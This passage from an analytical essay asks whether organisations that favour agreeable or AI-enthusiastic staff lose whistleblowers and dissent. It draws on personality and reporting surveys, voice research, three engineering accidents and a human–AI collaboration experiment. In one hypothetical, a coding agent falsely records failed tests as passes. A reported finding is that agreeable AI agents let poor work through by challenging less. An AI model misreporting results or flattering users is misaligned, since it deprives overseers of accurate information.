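| Fischer, 199 witnesses | Recalled reporting wrongdoing they had seen | −0.01 (HEXACO) | Conscientiousness 0.24, Honesty-Humility 0.21, openness 0.21 |
| Fischer and Gollwitzer, 724 | Said they would report | 0.01 (HEXACO) | Emotionality 0.12, conscientiousness 0.12 |
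| Bartuli and colleagues, 88 | Reported a manager at their own expense | – | Honesty-Humility 0.30 |
| Miceli and colleagues, over 3,000 | Recalled blowing the whistle | – | Proactive personality 0.25 |

The figures for the witnesses and for the hospital scenario were converted from $d$, the difference between reporters and non-reporters measured in standard deviations, using $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$. The formula treats the two groups as equal in size, and it reproduces the published correlations for the postbox experiment and the charity game.

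### Why the results differ

Fischer and colleagues help explain some of this by dividing the decision to report into four phases: noticing a practice and judging it wrong, feeling personally responsible, choosing among possible responses, and weighing drawbacks against benefits. Each phase has a feature that makes particular traits matter. The engineer with the shortened safety test must first decide whether calling four days "complete" is misconduct or a judgment call, and because this is ambiguous, a person's sense of fairness can influence the answer. Other people know about the test too, so a sense of duty matters. Going outside the company would feel disloyal. The engineer could also lose a promotion by reporting, while the benefits would go mostly to strangers.

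The phases can overlap or repeat. An engineer who concludes that complaining would be too risky may then decide that the test was the lead's responsibility after all. A trait can also help in one phase and hinder in another. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that agreeableness has no effect, or that its effects in different phases cancel out.

Fischer's witness study gives slight support to the second possibility. Agreeable people reported the wrongdoing they saw as often as others did, but they were less likely to say they had seen any. The chance of having noticed wrongdoing fell from about 31% to about 22% with a one standard deviation increase in agreeableness. This might explain the Norwegian regression, since Bjørkelo and colleagues asked only whether people had blown the whistle and did not separate out those who had never seen a reason to.

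There are two obvious explanations. Forgiving people may judge dubious practices more leniently, so an agreeable engineer could see the four-day test as a reasonable shortcut. Or agreeable people may end up in workplaces where there is less wrongdoing to see. Only the first is a problem for oversight. If leniency explained the whole difference, losing the less agreeable half of a workforce would reduce the share who notice wrongdoing from about 31% to 24%, and reports would fall by about a fifth. That is close to the fall in the earlier calculation with a correlation of −0.25. But Fischer had not predicted this result, and it comes from one survey of people's memories, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

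The witness study's result also runs against the prediction of Fischer and colleagues that agreeable people are more likely to see a practice as wrong. But they meant Big Five agreeableness, which includes compassion, while the witness study measured patience and forgiveness. Compassion might lead an engineer to notice more problems, and forgiveness might have the opposite effect.

How people have to object probably matters as well. In the game show, they could object only by contradicting a television host in front of an audience, which is especially unpleasant for an agreeable person, while the students in the postbox experiment could leave a note. This suggests that agreeableness holds people back mainly from open dissent, and much less from making a written report. The witness study offers a rough check. More agreeable witnesses were somewhat less likely to have confronted the wrongdoer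 directly, but with only 96 people the result could easily be due to chance.

The effect of conscientiousness depends on the act. Conscientious people gave stronger shocks in the game show, but conscientious witnesses were more likely to report wrongdoing. A sense of duty could explain both results, depending on what people think their duty is. In the studio, the host defined the task. At work, a conscientious engineer might feel bound by the release date, or by the written promise to test for two weeks. Fischer and colleagues expect that a code of conduct that names unacceptable practices would make some traits matter less, because it leaves less room for interpretation. By the same reasoning, if a rule required every shortened test to be labelled "incomplete", the labelling would depend less on who was checking.

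Stated intentions can also mislead. About 88% of the people in the hospital scenario said they would disclose, but only about half of the real witnesses had reported, and fewer than one in ten students did so in the postbox experiment. The wrongdoing differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Emotionality, the HEXACO trait that includes fearfulness and anxiety, was associated with slightly more willingness to report in the hospital scenario but with less reporting in the postbox experiment, perhaps because fearful people sincerely expect to speak up and then find that they can't. Among people who had reported real wrongdoing, those high in emotionality were less likely to have used internal channels.

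### What selection would have to remove

The "disagreeable dissenter" is therefore a fair description of some people who argue in discussions or defy an order to someone's face, though the evidence is only one laboratory study and one small follow-up. It does not describe the people who report wrongdoing. The correlation between agreeableness and reporting is probably nearer to −0.05 than to −0.25, so an organisation that selected for agreeable staff would lose very few reports from people who recognise a problem. The main reservation is that agreeable staff may recognise fewer problems.

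Oversight also needs open argument. An agreeable engineer who would report fraud may still say nothing when the lead makes a bad scientific judgment in a meeting, and most disputes about safety tests are over scientific judgments. A company that selected for agreeableness could therefore keep people who would report fraud but lose many of the small objections that make whistleblowing unnecessary.

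To reduce reporting itself, a selection process would have to remove people who are honest, conscientious, open to experience or inclined to take the initiative. Where studies find correlations for these traits, they are mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, so very harsh selection against one of them would do about as much damage as the −0.25 case. But the findings are inconsistent, and in the Norwegian study conscientiousness and openness had almost no relationship with whistleblowing.

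Few employers would deliberately get rid of conscientious people, but they could more easily lose open people by accident, for example by preferring applicants with conventional careers and opinions. People who were one standard deviation higher in openness were also more likely to have seen wrongdoing (about 43%, compared with 31%). Fischer suggests that open people are less prejudiced and so quicker to recognise discrimination, which was the most common kind of wrongdoing in the survey. Being less prejudiced would not help them notice that a safety test had been shortened.

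If AI-mediated work rewards flattery, Honesty-Humility is the trait to watch, because people who scored low on it were less likely to report in both the charity game and the witness study. Favouring agreeable people, who are patient and forgiving, would if anything favour higher scorers, because agreeableness and Honesty-Humility correlated at 0.28 in Fischer's sample.

Organisations also lose people by punishing them. Of the 90 people in the witness study who answered questions about retaliation, 61 had experienced some form of it after reporting, most often colleagues or managers withholding information they needed. Agreeable reporters did not describe significantly less retaliation than disagreeable ones. If retaliation drives people out, it probably removes those who reported, whatever their temperament, so a personality test of the remaining staff might show no change.

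## Workplace studies and accident investigations: when people speak up and what silence costs

Personality explains only a small part of the difference between people who report wrongdoing and people who keep quiet. Surveys of employees suggest that much of the rest depends on what people saw, how good their evidence is and whether they expect anyone to act. About a quarter to a half of witnesses report wrongdoing, depending on what the researchers count.

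### How often people report

Fischer and colleagues cite a survey at a large US military base in which 26% of employees who had observed wrongdoing reported it. The calculations above start from this figure. *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (2004) analyses the survey. Employees were more likely to report mismanagement, sexual harassment and unspecified legal violations than stealing, waste, discrimination or safety problems. Those who kept quiet mostly thought nothing could be done.

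A much larger Australian survey produced a higher figure. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown and colleagues, 2008) is based on answers from 7,663 employees of 118 government agencies. Respondents read a list of 38 kinds of wrongdoing, from bullying to bribery, and marked any for which they had direct evidence from the previous two years. About 71% marked at least one. Of these, 39% had formally reported the wrongdoing they considered most serious. Telling family or co-workers did not count as reporting.

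The gap between 26% and 39% may be partly due to different definitions of reporting. Brown and colleagues estimate that 29% of the Australian reports were part of someone's job, as when a manager reports a subordinate. Without these, about 27% of witnesses reported. But the 39% figure is more useful for AI oversight, because it includes people whose job is to report problems.

Neither figure allows for the possibility that one report is enough, so Brown and colleagues also looked at the 3,147 people who had seen something they considered very or extremely serious. About 53% had reported it, and another 18% had dealt with it themselves or knew that someone else had reported it. The remaining 29% had done nothing. This share was below 10% in some agencies and above 55% in at least one agency in each of the four jurisdictions. Brown and colleagues see this as evidence that an agency's culture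 matters a great deal. It probably does, but they included agencies with as few as ten such witnesses, and with so few, a share of 10% or 50% could easily occur by chance.

James Detert, a professor of business administration, describes in *What is 'organizational silence' and how does it impact the workers?* an online survey he has run since 2018. It suggests that workers stand up to their bosses about illegal, unethical or hurtful behaviour roughly one-third of the time. This measures how often people speak up, not how many witnesses ever make a formal report, so its similarity to the other two figures is partly a coincidence. The rate was not much higher for operational problems or ideas for improvement, and it was similar when the other person was a colleague with no power over the worker. If fear of the boss were the whole explanation, people should have been much readier to challenge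 colleagues.

In a classroom exercise, Detert also watched his students pitch ideas to two actors playing senior executives. The male actor made at least three demeaning remarks to the female one, and about half of the students never responded. More than three times as many students noticed the first remark as said anything about it, so failure to notice doesn't explain most of the silence.

All three surveys rely on self-reports, and people may remember themselves as braver than they were. Only about a third of the Australians who received a questionnaire returned it. The Australian survey also covered only current employees, so it missed anyone who had lost their job for reporting, which matters most for its findings on retaliation. At least 70% of those who had reported said that managers and colleagues treated them as well as before or better. In Fischer's study, about two-thirds of the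 Germans who had reported had experienced some retaliation, though the two studies asked different questions.

According to Lawyers Weekly's *Those who speak need reformed protection*, 97% of the Australian public-interest whistleblowers first reported internally, and fewer than 10% ever went to an outside agency or the media. If an AI company's employees behave similarly, outsiders will mostly hear about problems that the company has already had a chance to fix.

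### What they saw matters more than who they are

Brown and colleagues compared people who had reported outside their normal role with people who had seen wrongdoing and not reported it. The groups were very similar. Reporters rated their own initiative at 3.8 on a five-point scale and non-reporters at 3.7, and the two groups described themselves as equally hard-working. Reporters trusted management somewhat less (3.1 against 3.4), but reporting may well have caused this.

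Reporters differed from non-reporters more in the wrongdoing they had seen than in their personal characteristics. They rated it as more serious (4.0 against 3.5), and 26% of them had come across direct evidence such as documents, compared with 10% of non-reporters. Miceli and Near's *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (1985), a study of nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations, also found that people were more likely to blow the whistle on serious wrongdoing and when they had convincing evidence of it. An engineer who has the log showing when a test stopped is therefore better placed to object than one who has only a summary and a vague suspicion.

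Results on safety differ between the two large surveys, possibly because "safety problem" covers everything from a missing handrail to a risk of mass poisoning. At the American base, safety problems were among the things people were less likely to report. In Australia, about 60 people named a danger to public health or safety as the most serious thing they had seen, and roughly 35 of them had reported it. That is well above the general reporting rate of 39%, though the numbers are small.

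The Australians who stayed silent more often did so because they thought nothing would be done (38%) than because they feared reprisals (24%). Some lacked enough evidence (21%) or said that somebody else had already reported it (19%). These figures exclude people whose job it was to report, and respondents could give several reasons. Where people feared the wrongdoer, a supervisor or senior manager was involved in 82% of cases. Among those who did report, a sense of ethical responsibility was the most important reason on average, and the expectation of legal protection was the least important.

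### Psychological safety

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) is the best-known evidence that people speak more freely in some teams than in others. Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an American furniture manufacturer, including sales, production, management and product development teams. Members rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and how far their team engaged in "learning behaviour", which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Separately, 135 managers who received the teams' work rated their learning and performance.

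Teams that felt safer reported more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. The same people answered both sets of questions, so some of this may reflect how they felt about the team overall. The outside managers' ratings avoid that problem, and safety still correlated with their ratings of learning (0.60) and performance (0.47). Once Edmondson took learning behaviour into account, psychological safety no longer predicted performance. This fits the idea that feeling safe helps a team only if its members then discuss what is going wrong.

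These correlations are much larger than those between personality and whistleblowing, but the two are not directly comparable. Edmondson averaged the answers within each team, which removes much of the random variation between individuals. She also measured everything at about the same time, so success may have made some teams feel safe. Most learning behaviour is also less risky than telling a boss that a product is dangerous.

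The more important result for the question of selection is that members of the same team tended to agree about how safe it was to speak up, while teams in the same company differed. Resources and support from the company, together with coaching by the team leader, explained about half of the variation between teams. One member of a management team said that colleagues tried to work out what the leader wanted to hear before saying what they thought. A company could have that problem even if none of the people it hired disliked conflict.

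Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, which can make people less willing to disagree. People on a close, friendly team could therefore be reluctant to say that a safety test was too short.

### Why ordinary appraisal can penalise warnings

The most useful summary of research on voice is *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017), which pools the results of many studies. Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine sorted the possible causes of voice into five groups to find which cause in each group best predicted voice.

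| Group of predictors | Strongest predictor in the group | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions | Personal initiative | Starting things without being told to |
| Attitudes to the job and organisation | Felt responsibility | Feeling obliged to bring about improvements |
| Emotions and beliefs | Engagement | Being energetic and absorbed in one's work |
| Behaviour of leaders | Leader–member exchange | Having a good working relationship with one's boss |
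| Context | Positive workplace climate | Working in a generally supportive place |

This ranking is within groups, so it doesn't show whether disposition matters more than leadership or climate. It does suggest that all three matter, and that the relevant disposition is initiative. *A meta-analysis of empowerment and voice as transmitters of high-performance managerial practices*, a later paper by the same researchers (Chamberlin, Newton and LePine), adds that employees speak up when management practices give them opportunities to contribute, so an employer can change how much people speak up without changing their dispositions.

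Suggestions (promotive voice) and warnings (prohibitive voice) have somewhat different predictors. In a 2012 study that followed 239 Chinese retail workers, Liang and colleagues found that psychological safety was the best predictor of later warnings, while a sense of obligation was the best predictor of later suggestions. If this pattern holds, a company where speaking up became less safe would lose warnings first.

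Chamberlin and colleagues found that people who made more suggestions tended to perform better at their jobs, while people who gave more warnings tended to perform worse. Studies in this field usually measure performance by supervisor ratings. Combining suggestions and warnings into a single measure hides the difference between them, because the combined measure has a moderate positive association with performance. A company that rewards employees for speaking up could therefore be rewarding mainly those who make suggestions.

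The result has at least three possible explanations. Supervisors may give lower ratings to people who criticise their decisions, warnings may take time away from other work, or people on troubled projects may have both more to warn about and weaker results. The meta-analysis cannot show which explanation is right. In each case, though, a company that promotes the employees with the best ratings will tend to promote fewer of those who warn, even if no manager wants to silence anyone.

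The effect on who works at the company may still be small. Suppose that performance ratings had a correlation of −0.1 with readiness to warn, an illustrative figure. By the earlier formula, keeping the better-rated half of the staff would lower average readiness by only 0.08 standard deviations. Several rounds of promotion could have a larger effect on senior managers, who decide which warnings to act on. I suspect the effect on behaviour is bigger, because employees need only see one critic get a poor rating to conclude that speaking up is risky.

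### What dissent is worth

Warnings that lower an individual's rating may still help the team. In *The Content of the Message Matters* (2017), Li, Liao, Tangirala and Firth studied production teams and looked at productivity and safety separately. Teams whose members made more suggestions later improved their productivity, while those whose members gave more warnings later improved their safety. Managers who are judged on output have an obvious reason to prefer the suggestions.

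Dissent may also improve how other people think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that a sincere minority helps a group even when the minority is wrong, because it makes the others consider the problem from more sides. Many organisations try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the prevailing view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. In some groups, one person argued for a minority position that they really held. In others, the person argued for it because someone had asked them to. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than the groups with a devil's advocate, whatever those groups knew about the advocate's real opinion.

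A related experiment suggested a reason. People who had listened to a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original view. They may have treated the objections as an exercise and practised answering them. This gives some reason to doubt that an appointed critic, or an AI system instructed to object, could fully replace a colleague who really thinks the test was too short. But the experiments compared kinds of dissent among people with nothing at stake. At work, an appointed critic has a large advantage over a sincere one because nobody can blame them for disagreeing.

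In real teams, dissent is useful only if the team acts on it. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation*, studied a set of self-managed teams and a set of teams drawn from several departments. Teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if their members took a large part in making decisions. The same condition probably applies to preventing accidents, although that is a different outcome from innovation.

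Staff reports also help organisations detect wrongdoing, but their contribution is easy to exaggerate. Managers and investigators in the Australian study rated them as more important for detection than audits or routine controls. In 76 agencies with suitable records, staff reports accounted for 67% of cases of known or suspected wrongdoing over two years. However, half of these cases were categorised as "other", and staff had reported nearly all of those. Without that category, the share was 34%. For defective administration, which includes incompetent decisions and failure to correct serious mistakes, it was only 15%. The agencies found most known cases of this kind in other ways, which is some evidence against the claim that oversight fails without people who speak up, though the figures exclude undetected cases.

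### Three accidents

Accident investigations are the usual source for the claim that silence kills people. The official reports on accidents involving two space shuttles and an airliner support the reading that people did object and their organisations failed to act. This differs from a common reading, in which the organisation had become so conformist that nobody was left to object.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, argued on a conference call with NASA that it was too cold to fly. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings in the booster joints and let hot gas escape. Thiokol at first agreed with its engineers and recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature at the coldest launch so far. NASA managers objected strongly, and one said he was appalled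 by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer.

Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again but stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. One senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign the new recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The next day a booster joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

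The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. Lower-level NASA managers had treated the matter as settled. The commission also found a serious weakness in the argument that night, because people had looked only at earlier flights with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The engineers had the courage to object, but they had not put together the best evidence available to them. When the commission included the undamaged flights, the link between cold and damage was much clearer. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

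In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessing the damage asked several times, through different channels, for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the images, and the request went no further. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it up the chain of command. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing its crew of seven.

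The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. The engineers needed images to prove the danger but could not get them without proof. They spoke up first and became quieter later. Rocha had already asked for the images and failed to get them before he wrote the email he never sent, though that email alone could make him look silent.

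Two **Boeing 737 MAX** airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. A US House of Representatives committee found in its 2020 final report that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the plane, about this test result.

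The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees it had authorised to check the company's work on its behalf. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a Boeing production manager, urged the head of the 737 programme to stop the production line because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but the line kept running. The official investigations traced the crashes mainly to the software, the sensor and failures of certification, training and maintenance. Pierson's case therefore shows how the company handled dissent, but not that listening to him would have prevented the crashes.

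### Missing, or overruled?

In all three cases, someone inside the organization had noticed something important and raised it with a person who could have acted or passed it on, so at least some dissenters were present. In the Challenger and Columbia cases, managers overruled or deflected them, and their objections then weakened as they moved up the hierarchy.

The 737 MAX case is more mixed. An engineer asked the right question, but employees with a duty to the regulator knew things that the regulator did not. Pilots did not know the software existed before the first crash. This is close to a witness effect, because people who might have objected never received the facts.

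These cases expose a gap in the earlier model, which gave the chance that at least one witness objects. Oversight also needs somebody to act on the objection. If each of $n$ witnesses objects with probability $p$, and each objection succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a correction is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

In the earlier example of ten witnesses, each with a one-in-five chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection was 89%. If only a quarter of objections succeed, the chance of a correction is 40%, assuming each objection is judged independently. If one manager decides about all of them on the same grounds, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only about 22% ($0.25 \times 0.89$). Doubling the number of witnesses to 20 would then raise it to only about 25%.

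The last figure is probably too pessimistic, because eight engineers may persuade a manager whom one could not. Even so, when a single person can dismiss every objection, hiring more argumentative staff seems to help less than giving them a second person to go to. On the night before the Challenger launch, a third or fourth objecting engineer in Utah might have changed nothing, but a phone call to the officials who gave the final approval might have stopped the launch.

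These cases call for caution. Hindsight makes the right warning stand out from all the others. Large engineering projects produce many objections, and managers who stopped for every one would never launch. We can't judge how badly NASA treated dissent without knowing how often it overruled engineers who turned out to be wrong, and investigators had no reason to count those occasions.

Investigators also find people who spoke up much more easily than people who did not. Boisjoly left memos and Rocha left a draft email. An engineer who had the same worry but let it go left no record, unless they later admitted it. So the reports show that some people dissented, but not how many others stayed silent.

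Finally, accidents are by definition the cases in which dissent failed. When an objection works, the launch is delayed or the part is replaced, and no commission investigates. The Australian survey gives some idea of more typical outcomes: 56% of public-interest whistleblowers knew that their report had led to an investigation, and 56% of those said that things had improved as a result. So 31% of all of them reported both an investigation and an improvement.

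## Experiments and employer records: does AI-mediated work reward agreeable people?

Agreeable people tended to earn less than disagreeable ones before anyone worked with AI agents, so AI-mediated work would have to overcome that disadvantage before it could fill organisations with people who avoid conflict. The most relevant experiment offers little evidence that it does. Agreeable people rated their teamwork with an AI agent more highly, but they did not produce better work. Some employers have begun to reward employees for using AI, which may disadvantage critics of AI more than disagreeable people in general.

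### Pay and promotion before AI

*Do Nice Guys-and Gals-Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found across four studies that agreeable people earned less, with a larger penalty for men. Metro's *Study nice guys really do finish last* reported an 18% pay gap between less and more agreeable men, based on surveys of about 10,000 workers over some 20 years. According to the Mendoza School of Business, the researchers took account of the kinds of jobs people had, which makes it less likely that agreeable people earned less simply because they chose lower-paid work. The fourth study was an experiment, and Judge and colleagues interpreted its results as evidence of a backlash against agreeable men for not behaving as people expect men to.

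Lower pay need not drive agreeable people out. According to The Psychologist, they were also more satisfied with life and less stressed, and had stronger social networks, so they may be slower to leave than better-paid colleagues who often argue. An organisation could therefore pay agreeable people less and still keep more of them, which matters because oversight depends more on who stays than on who earns the most.

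Pay is also a poor guide to who gets power. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson and colleagues (2020) measured students' personalities and followed them up about 14 years later. The disagreeable people had gained no more power than anyone else. Being more forceful helped them, but getting on worse with colleagues cancelled out the benefit. So the baseline for promotion is probably close to neutral, while that for pay favours disagreeable people, especially men.

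Whether agreeable people are good for a team seems to depend on the work. Lim, Bentley and colleagues (2023), in *Kill chaos with kindness*, tried to explain why agreeableness, unlike the other Big Five traits, had no consistent relationship with team performance. They used computer simulations to find the mixtures of traits that did best and worst, then checked the resulting predictions against records of 3,698 people in 593 teams. Agreeableness helped when the task was uncertain. This is one reason to think AI could come to favour agreeable people, because a company that changes its tools and job descriptions every few months gives its teams more uncertain work. But a manager may give most of the credit for a team's success to its most forceful member.

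### Making advertisements with an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how personality affects work with AI agents. They ran a preregistered experiment in October 2024 with 1,258 people in the United States. Each person had 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report with an AI agent. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants earned $9, plus a chance of a $100 bonus based on the number and quality of their advertisements.

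Participants first answered ten questions about their own personality. Ju and Aral then prompted each agent to show a high or low level of each Big Five trait, chosen at random. The teams made 7,266 advertisements. Another 1,168 people used seven-point scales to rate the text, the image and how likely they were to click. Ju and Aral also ran about 2,000 advertisements on the social network X, where they received nearly 5 million impressions. Some of these advertisements came from a parallel part of the experiment in which two people worked together.

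For one human trait and one agent trait, the statistical model is

$$Y = \beta_h T_h + \beta_a T_a + \beta_{ha} T_h T_a + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is an outcome such as text quality, $T_h$ is the person's score on the trait from 0 to 1, $T_a$ is 1 if the agent has a high level of its trait and 0 if it has a low level, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The coefficient $\beta_{ha}$ measures how much more the person's trait matters with one kind of agent than with the other. Since about half of the agents had a high level, the average difference between the most and least agreeable people is $\beta_h + \beta_{ha}/2$. The full model has 25 such pairings.

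Ju and Aral focused mainly on the pairings because they wanted to know whether companies should match agents to employees. The average across agents matters more for the worry about selection. An employer that promotes whoever does the best work with AI will end up with more agreeable staff only if agreeable people do better on average with the agents that employees use.

After the task, participants answered 35 questions about their teamwork, covering matters such as communication, coordination and mutual support. More agreeable people did give higher ratings, both for the task side of teamwork (p < 0.01) and for the social side (p < 0.001). These p-values mean that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern, but they don't show how large the difference was. Nobody else rated the teamwork, so agreeable people may be generous judges who would have rated any partner kindly.

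Independent raters scored the advertisements, and Ju and Aral report no overall effect of human agreeableness on those ratings. Their companion paper, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026), compares people who worked with an AI agent to people who worked with another person. In a March 2025 version, which pools the two groups, the coefficients for agreeableness were 0.032 for text, −0.025 for images and 0.024 for the likelihood of clicking, none of them statistically significant. By comparison, working with an agent instead of a person raised the text rating by 0.32 points.

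All of these figures for human agreeableness are correlations, because Ju and Aral could assign personalities to the agents but not to the people. Agreeable participants may have differed from the others in age, occupation or experience with AI. The personality test also had only ten questions, two of which measured agreeableness: whether participants were generally trusting and whether they tended to find fault with others. Fault-finding is close to what oversight needs, but two answers contain a lot of random error, which could hide a weak relationship with the quality of someone's work.

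Some pairings seemed to matter for agreeable people. In a November 2025 version of the paper, they wrote better text but submitted fewer advertisements when their agent was neurotic, meaning anxious and easily upset. With an agent high in openness, they submitted more advertisements but with worse images. I would not rely on either result. Testing 25 pairings on ten outcomes (six aspects of teamwork, three ratings and the number of advertisements) makes 250 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 12 would look significant even if no pairing had any effect. When the paper appeared in a journal, MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026) listed the six pairings that had most clearly helped or harmed quality, and none involved agreeable people.

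One of the six did involve an agreeable agent. Conscientious people made worse advertisements with one, and Ju and Aral assigned the agents' personalities at random, which strengthens the evidence that the agent caused this. They suggest that agreeable agents challenge a person's work less and so let more poor work through. If that is right, disagreement had some value even in a task this harmless. Ju and Aral have a commercial interest in such findings because they co-founded a company that develops personalised AI.

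This is not direct evidence about who gets promoted. The participants had no boss, no rivals and no reputation to protect, and nobody had to deliver bad news about a product. The experiment tested only whether agreeable people produce better work with AI, which is one step on the way to promotion. It found no sign that they do, so an employer that promotes on results would have no new reason to favour them. But an employer that asks staff how well they collaborate with AI might favour agreeable people by accident, because they would rate themselves higher.

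The agent is also out of date. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Ju and Aral's software prompted it every ten seconds to either act or wait. People who now give an agent a day's work and read the result talk with it much less, so a pleasant manner may matter even less than it did in the experiment.

### Appraisals that reward AI use

Employers can also judge people on whether they use AI at all. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that using AI effectively was now a basic expectation of everyone, and that the company would add questions about it to performance and peer reviews. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in a podcast interview that August that he had given engineers about a week to start using AI coding tools, then met with those who hadn't and dismissed the ones who had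 no good reason.

Neither Lütke nor Armstrong asked for agreeable staff. Lütke described using AI as a skill that people learn through practice. Armstrong's deadline was more a test of whether engineers would do as he told them. In the French game show, agreeable people and conscientious people obeyed the host for longer, so a deadline like Armstrong's probably favours both groups slightly. It may also favour people who are open to experience and like new tools, and in Fischer's survey open people were more likely to notice wrongdoing and report it. The overall effect on oversight could therefore go either way.

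A rule about AI usage is a more direct threat to people who have doubts about AI. Suppose the engineer with the shortened safety test stops using a coding agent because it has twice recorded a failed test as a pass. If the company counts how often people use the agent, this engineer looks the same as a colleague who never installed it. A reviewer who asks for examples of how well people use AI could instead credit the engineer for catching the false results. So whether critics of AI do worse under such a policy depends a lot on what the reviewer asks. A company could also lose its best-informed critics without any change in the average agreeableness of its staff.

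Peer reviews could make this better or worse. Colleagues may resent someone who keeps questioning the AI-written work they pass on. But many of the Microsoft employees surveyed by Choudhuri and colleagues were annoyed by co-workers who accept whatever the model produces. Those employees might give better reviews to someone who checks it.

Employees can fake enthusiasm for AI more easily than skill with it. If they know their manager wants to hear about AI, they can praise it in meetings and run trivial tasks through it to raise their usage numbers. Rewarding enthusiasm would therefore favor flattery more than agreeableness and select against people high in Honesty-Humility, which is more worrying for reporting than selecting for agreeableness.

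### Hiring and layoffs

Both applicants and employers use AI in hiring. Ju and Aral cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI help with writing résumés increased hiring by 8%. This rewards applicants for having the help, whatever their temperament. As more applicants use AI, employers also learn less about an applicant from a well-written application.

Personality questionnaires have a similar problem. *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (Salecha et al., 2024) found that models shift their answers towards the admired end of each trait. An applicant who has a chatbot fill in the questionnaire will probably look more agreeable than they are. An employer who picks the applicants who score highest on agreeableness would then be selecting partly for agreeableness and partly for willingness to cheat.

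AI can also conduct the interview. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a field experiment that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and more of them were still in the job a month later. These results don't show whether the people hired were more agreeable. I would guess that an AI interviewer reduces the advantage of charming the recruiter, because the recruiter who decides has never met the applicant. Software that scored applicants on a warm tone of voice would again favor people who can sound warm, whether or not they are cooperative once hired.

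When companies cut staff because of AI, they may choose which jobs to cut rather than which people. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Support work requires patience with angry customers, so cuts like these may remove more agreeable people than cuts among engineers would. Julie Sweet, the chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, told investors the same year that it was letting people go where it saw no realistic way to retrain them. She was describing a test of skills, but a manager applying it might well judge an argumentative sceptic impossible to retrain.

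Within a team, somebody still has to choose who leaves. If managers go by past ratings, they will tend to dismiss people who give warnings, because those people often already have lower ratings. A manager could also use an AI-related cut as a pretext for getting rid of a critic.

The number of people who leave may matter more than their personalities. In Ju and Aral's experiment, two people working together submitted an average of 7.6 advertisements, and one person with an agent submitted 5.8. An employer who replaced one member of each pair with an agent would keep about three quarters of the output with half the staff. Only one person could then notice a false claim in an advertisement before it went out.

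### When getting on with colleagues matters less

AI might even benefit disagreeable people. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, disagreeable people gained from being forceful but lost those gains through bad relationships with colleagues. If an agent can do a task that used to require a colleague's help, a bad relationship with that colleague matters less. A blunt specialist who once needed favours from three other teams could get much of the work done alone. Ju and Aral make the similar point that people don't have to build rapport with an AI partner, encourage it or repair the relationship after a disagreement.

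Ju and Aral's data fit this. People who worked with an agent devoted a smaller share of their messages to social and emotional matters and a larger share to the task. The value of those social messages also seemed to depend on the partner. The table shows the difference associated with a ten-percentage-point higher share of social and emotional messages, which I calculated from their regression results.

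| Outcome | Working with another person | Working with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements submitted per person | +0.42 | −0.06 |
| Text rating (seven-point scale) | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Image rating | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Likelihood of clicking | +0.02 | −0.04 |

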